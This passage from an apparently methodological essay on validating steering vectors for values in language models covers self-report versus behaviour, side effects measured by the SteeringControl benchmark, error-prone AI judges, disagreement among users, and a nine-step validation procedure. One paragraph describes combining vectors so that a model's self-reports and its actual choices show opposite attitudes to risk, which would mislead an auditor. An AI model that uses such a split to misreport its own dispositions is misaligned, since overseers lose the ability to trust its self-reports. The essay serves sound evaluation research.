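| The model's own choices | In 16 of 16 | None beyond random | 74% |
| Instructions for the task | Weak | Weak | 32% |

A vector made from descriptions of a risk-taker led the models to describe themselves as risk-takers but did not change their choices. Vectors made from choices changed the models' choices but not their self-descriptions. Only vectors made from instructions affected both, and this combined effect mostly disappeared once the researchers removed twelve directions that tracked particular wording, mainly words about quantity.

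The two kinds of vector were also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them. When they added a behaviour vector to a self-report vector, behaviour and self-report shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report vector, the models' self-reports and behaviour showed opposite attitudes to risk in 77% of cases. An auditor who asked such a model about its attitude to risk would get a confident but wrong answer. The combined vectors mostly had the same effects as the separate ones, which is some evidence for linearity.

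Risk-taking is not a moral value, and choices in a game are a narrow kind of behaviour, so a vector built from them might not carry over to an agent managing someone's savings. The result still casts doubt on the standard way to extract a vector for honesty or kindness, which starts with a prompt describing an honest or kind character. Vectors from that kind of source changed self-reports but not behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested their persona vectors on written answers to varied questions, which is better than using a questionnaire but still tests what a model says it would do rather than its actions.

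Asking the model whether it notices the vector does not solve this problem. In some experiments, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an unusual thought. Shiller (2026) reproduced such experiments on many models in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent self-knowledge. Shiller adds that only the leading companies can examine the models most likely to have real introspection. For open models, at least, researchers need to test a vector's effect on conduct separately, using tasks where the model has to choose or act and would gain something from a dishonest or unkind choice.

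### Off-target effects

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may also change much else, and it may not change the intended behaviour consistently. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which tested difference in means on 36 sets of two-choice questions, starts from earlier findings that steering works well for some behaviours and has the opposite of the intended effect for others.

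*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures the side effects of steering. It has 17 datasets and compares five steering methods on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method steers one of three target behaviours: social bias, hallucination, or how the model handles harmful requests. The benchmark then measures ten untargeted behaviours, including sycophancy, claiming human traits, prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, political leaning, everyday moral judgement and expert-level reasoning.

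Effectiveness measures success on the targets as the average share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes. It divides by that gap even when a score falls, a flaw that Liu and colleagues removed from their own measure. Entanglement measures how far the ten other behaviours moved.

Siu and colleagues found that success depends on the particular combination of method, model and target, and that a poor combination can cause severe side effects. One team's test results may therefore not carry over to another team's use of the same method. An average across methods or behaviours also describes few real cases. If nine behaviours move by 1 percentage point and the tenth moves by 30, the average is 3.9 points, which looks harmless. The study therefore also reports each behaviour separately.

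Its separate results are also uncertain. Four of the social behaviours have only 110 test prompts each. For a rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so a change of a few points could easily be noise. Five methods, two models, three targets and ten other behaviours give at least 300 changes to inspect, so about 15 could again look significant by chance. A large change is much more credible if it appears in both models or recurs in a second run on new prompts.

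Researchers often check for side effects only with MMLU, which tests general knowledge, one of the things a value vector is least likely to disturb. The audit of preventative steering found large changes in safety that did not show up in MMLU scores. As a quick check before full testing, Siu and colleagues measure how much a vector changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions and discard it if the change exceeds a limit. This screens out vectors that disrupt the model generally, but it could miss one that makes the model more sycophantic only when users express opinions.

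Conditional steering, which the benchmark includes, can limit side effects by applying the vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to those of the prompts it is meant for. Like Jin and colleagues' gate, it does not reduce side effects when the vector is applied. A fair test therefore needs prompts that trigger the steering and also involve other values, such as a request for honest criticism of a poem written for a dying parent.

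### Fallible judges and people who disagree

Checking whether a vector represents a value requires judging whether an answer is, for example, honest or kind. For written answers, the judge is nearly always another AI model. SteeringControl uses one model to judge harmful answers, another for hallucination and a third for the social behaviours. A difference between two behaviours in its results may therefore be partly due to a difference between judges.

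A judge that makes mistakes at a constant rate mostly makes real effects look smaller. A judge whose error rate changes with steering is a greater danger. Suppose that half of a model's answers are honest, both before and after steering, and that the judge recognises every honest answer but mistakes 10% of the dishonest ones for honest. It reports 55% honesty. If the vector also makes the wording more formal, and the judge mistakes 30% of formal-sounding dishonest answers for honest, it reports 65% after steering, a gain of ten points with no change in honesty. The best check is to have people label a sample of steered and unsteered answers without knowing which are which, then calculate the judge's error rate for each group.

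People's labels solve this problem only where people agree, and they often disagree about values. Taking the difference in means hides this disagreement. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks bluntness and the second tracks accuracy. Half of the users prefer blunter and more accurate answers, a difference of (2, 1), and half prefer gentler and more accurate ones, a difference of (−2, 1). The average vector is (0, 1), which shows the agreement about accuracy but not the disagreement about bluntness. If 70% of users prefer blunter answers, the average is (0.8, 1), and steering along it makes the model blunter for everyone, including the 30% who prefer gentler answers.

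In a thesis, Diaconescu tested the average vector and a personal one on the same data. The data came from PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds rated models' answers, often on contested subjects. The average vector came from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each new answer, and Diaconescu measured how far that rating was from the rating of the answer the user had preferred. At a coefficient of 0.3, the mean distance fell by 31%, but the change was not statistically significant. At 0.6, it fell by 24% (p = 0.007), which was the only significant result among the five coefficients tested and remains significant after a correction for five tests.

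Steering moved the model further from what some users wanted, but this can't be seen in the average. One user had written, "I think assisted suicide should be illegal". The unsteered model replied with a question that challenged this view, while the steered model hedged. The user had preferred an answer that engaged with the subject, so steering more than doubled the model's distance from that preference, from 0.0215 to 0.0531.

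Diaconescu built personal vectors by extracting four directions, for toxicity, insults to identity, profanity and threats, and weighting them by each user's past ratings. The better version made the preferred answer relatively more likely in about 60% of 197 cases, where chance would give 50%. The average vector did worse, but the difference was within sampling error, so the thesis doesn't establish that personal vectors are better. Users whose preferences were weak or cancelled out got very short vectors, which hardly steered the model. Toxicity is also a poor measure of what people disagree about, since two answers that take opposite sides on assisted suicide can have the same toxicity score.

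When people really disagree about a value, more data won't produce a single correct vector for it. Researchers can extract a separate vector for each group of people and report how much the vectors differ. An average is a fair summary if the vectors point in the same direction. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow, and it is better to make that decision openly than to let the largest group in the data decide by default.

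### A validation procedure

A team can combine these remedies into one procedure, for example to show that a vector makes a model more honest.

1. Write down the claim before extracting anything, including the result that would refute it. "The model will admit its own mistakes more often when users ask" is testable in a way that "this is the honesty direction" is not. Set a limit for acceptable side effects at the same time.
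2. Extract the vector by at least two methods and from two sets of texts, with contrasting examples that share their wording and setting. If groups of people disagree about what counts as honest, extract one vector for each group.
3. Choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts. Give the same search to 19 or more random vectors and to a vector for something pleasant that has no moral content.
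4. Test every vector once, at its best setting, on new prompts in a different format. Report the share of prompts on which steering made the model less honest as well as the average change.
5. Subtract the vector, project it out, and try strengths above and below the chosen one. If the model will run with several vectors at once, test them together.
6. Measure written answers and actions as well as questionnaires, on tasks where lying pays.
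7. At the chosen strength, measure behaviours that nobody meant to change, such as refusal, sycophancy and fluency in long answers.
8. Have people label a sample of the answers without knowing which ones came from the steered model. If a probe is part of the evidence, use one that played no part in training, since training on a probe may make it unreliable.
9. Repeat the tests on other models, and on the same model after further fine-tuning.

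Many published studies now include random vectors, and most studies that steer try more than one strength. The equal search in step 3 is much rarer. Even La Cava and Tagarelli, who included a vector for pleasant events, searched for the best layer only for the moral vector.

Studies usually check for side effects with a test of general knowledge and perhaps one of fluency. Few studies of value vectors compare a model's self-reports with its actions under the same steering, and fewer still extract separate vectors for people who disagree. Replication is also limited. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) note in *Steering off Course* that earlier steering studies mostly report results on a few models, and several of the fine-tuning experiments with vectors rest on a single training run.

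Teams omit some checks partly because they take so much work. Testing 20 vectors at 60 settings with 50 prompts each produces 60,000 answers for a judge to score before the final test begins. Teams can reduce this work by using short answers during the search and saving long ones for the final test, or by trying fewer settings, which also lowers the number of false findings. Other omissions take little work to fix. Writing down the claim in advance takes an afternoon, and a team that has already scored every prompt can report how many scores moved the wrong way without running the model again.
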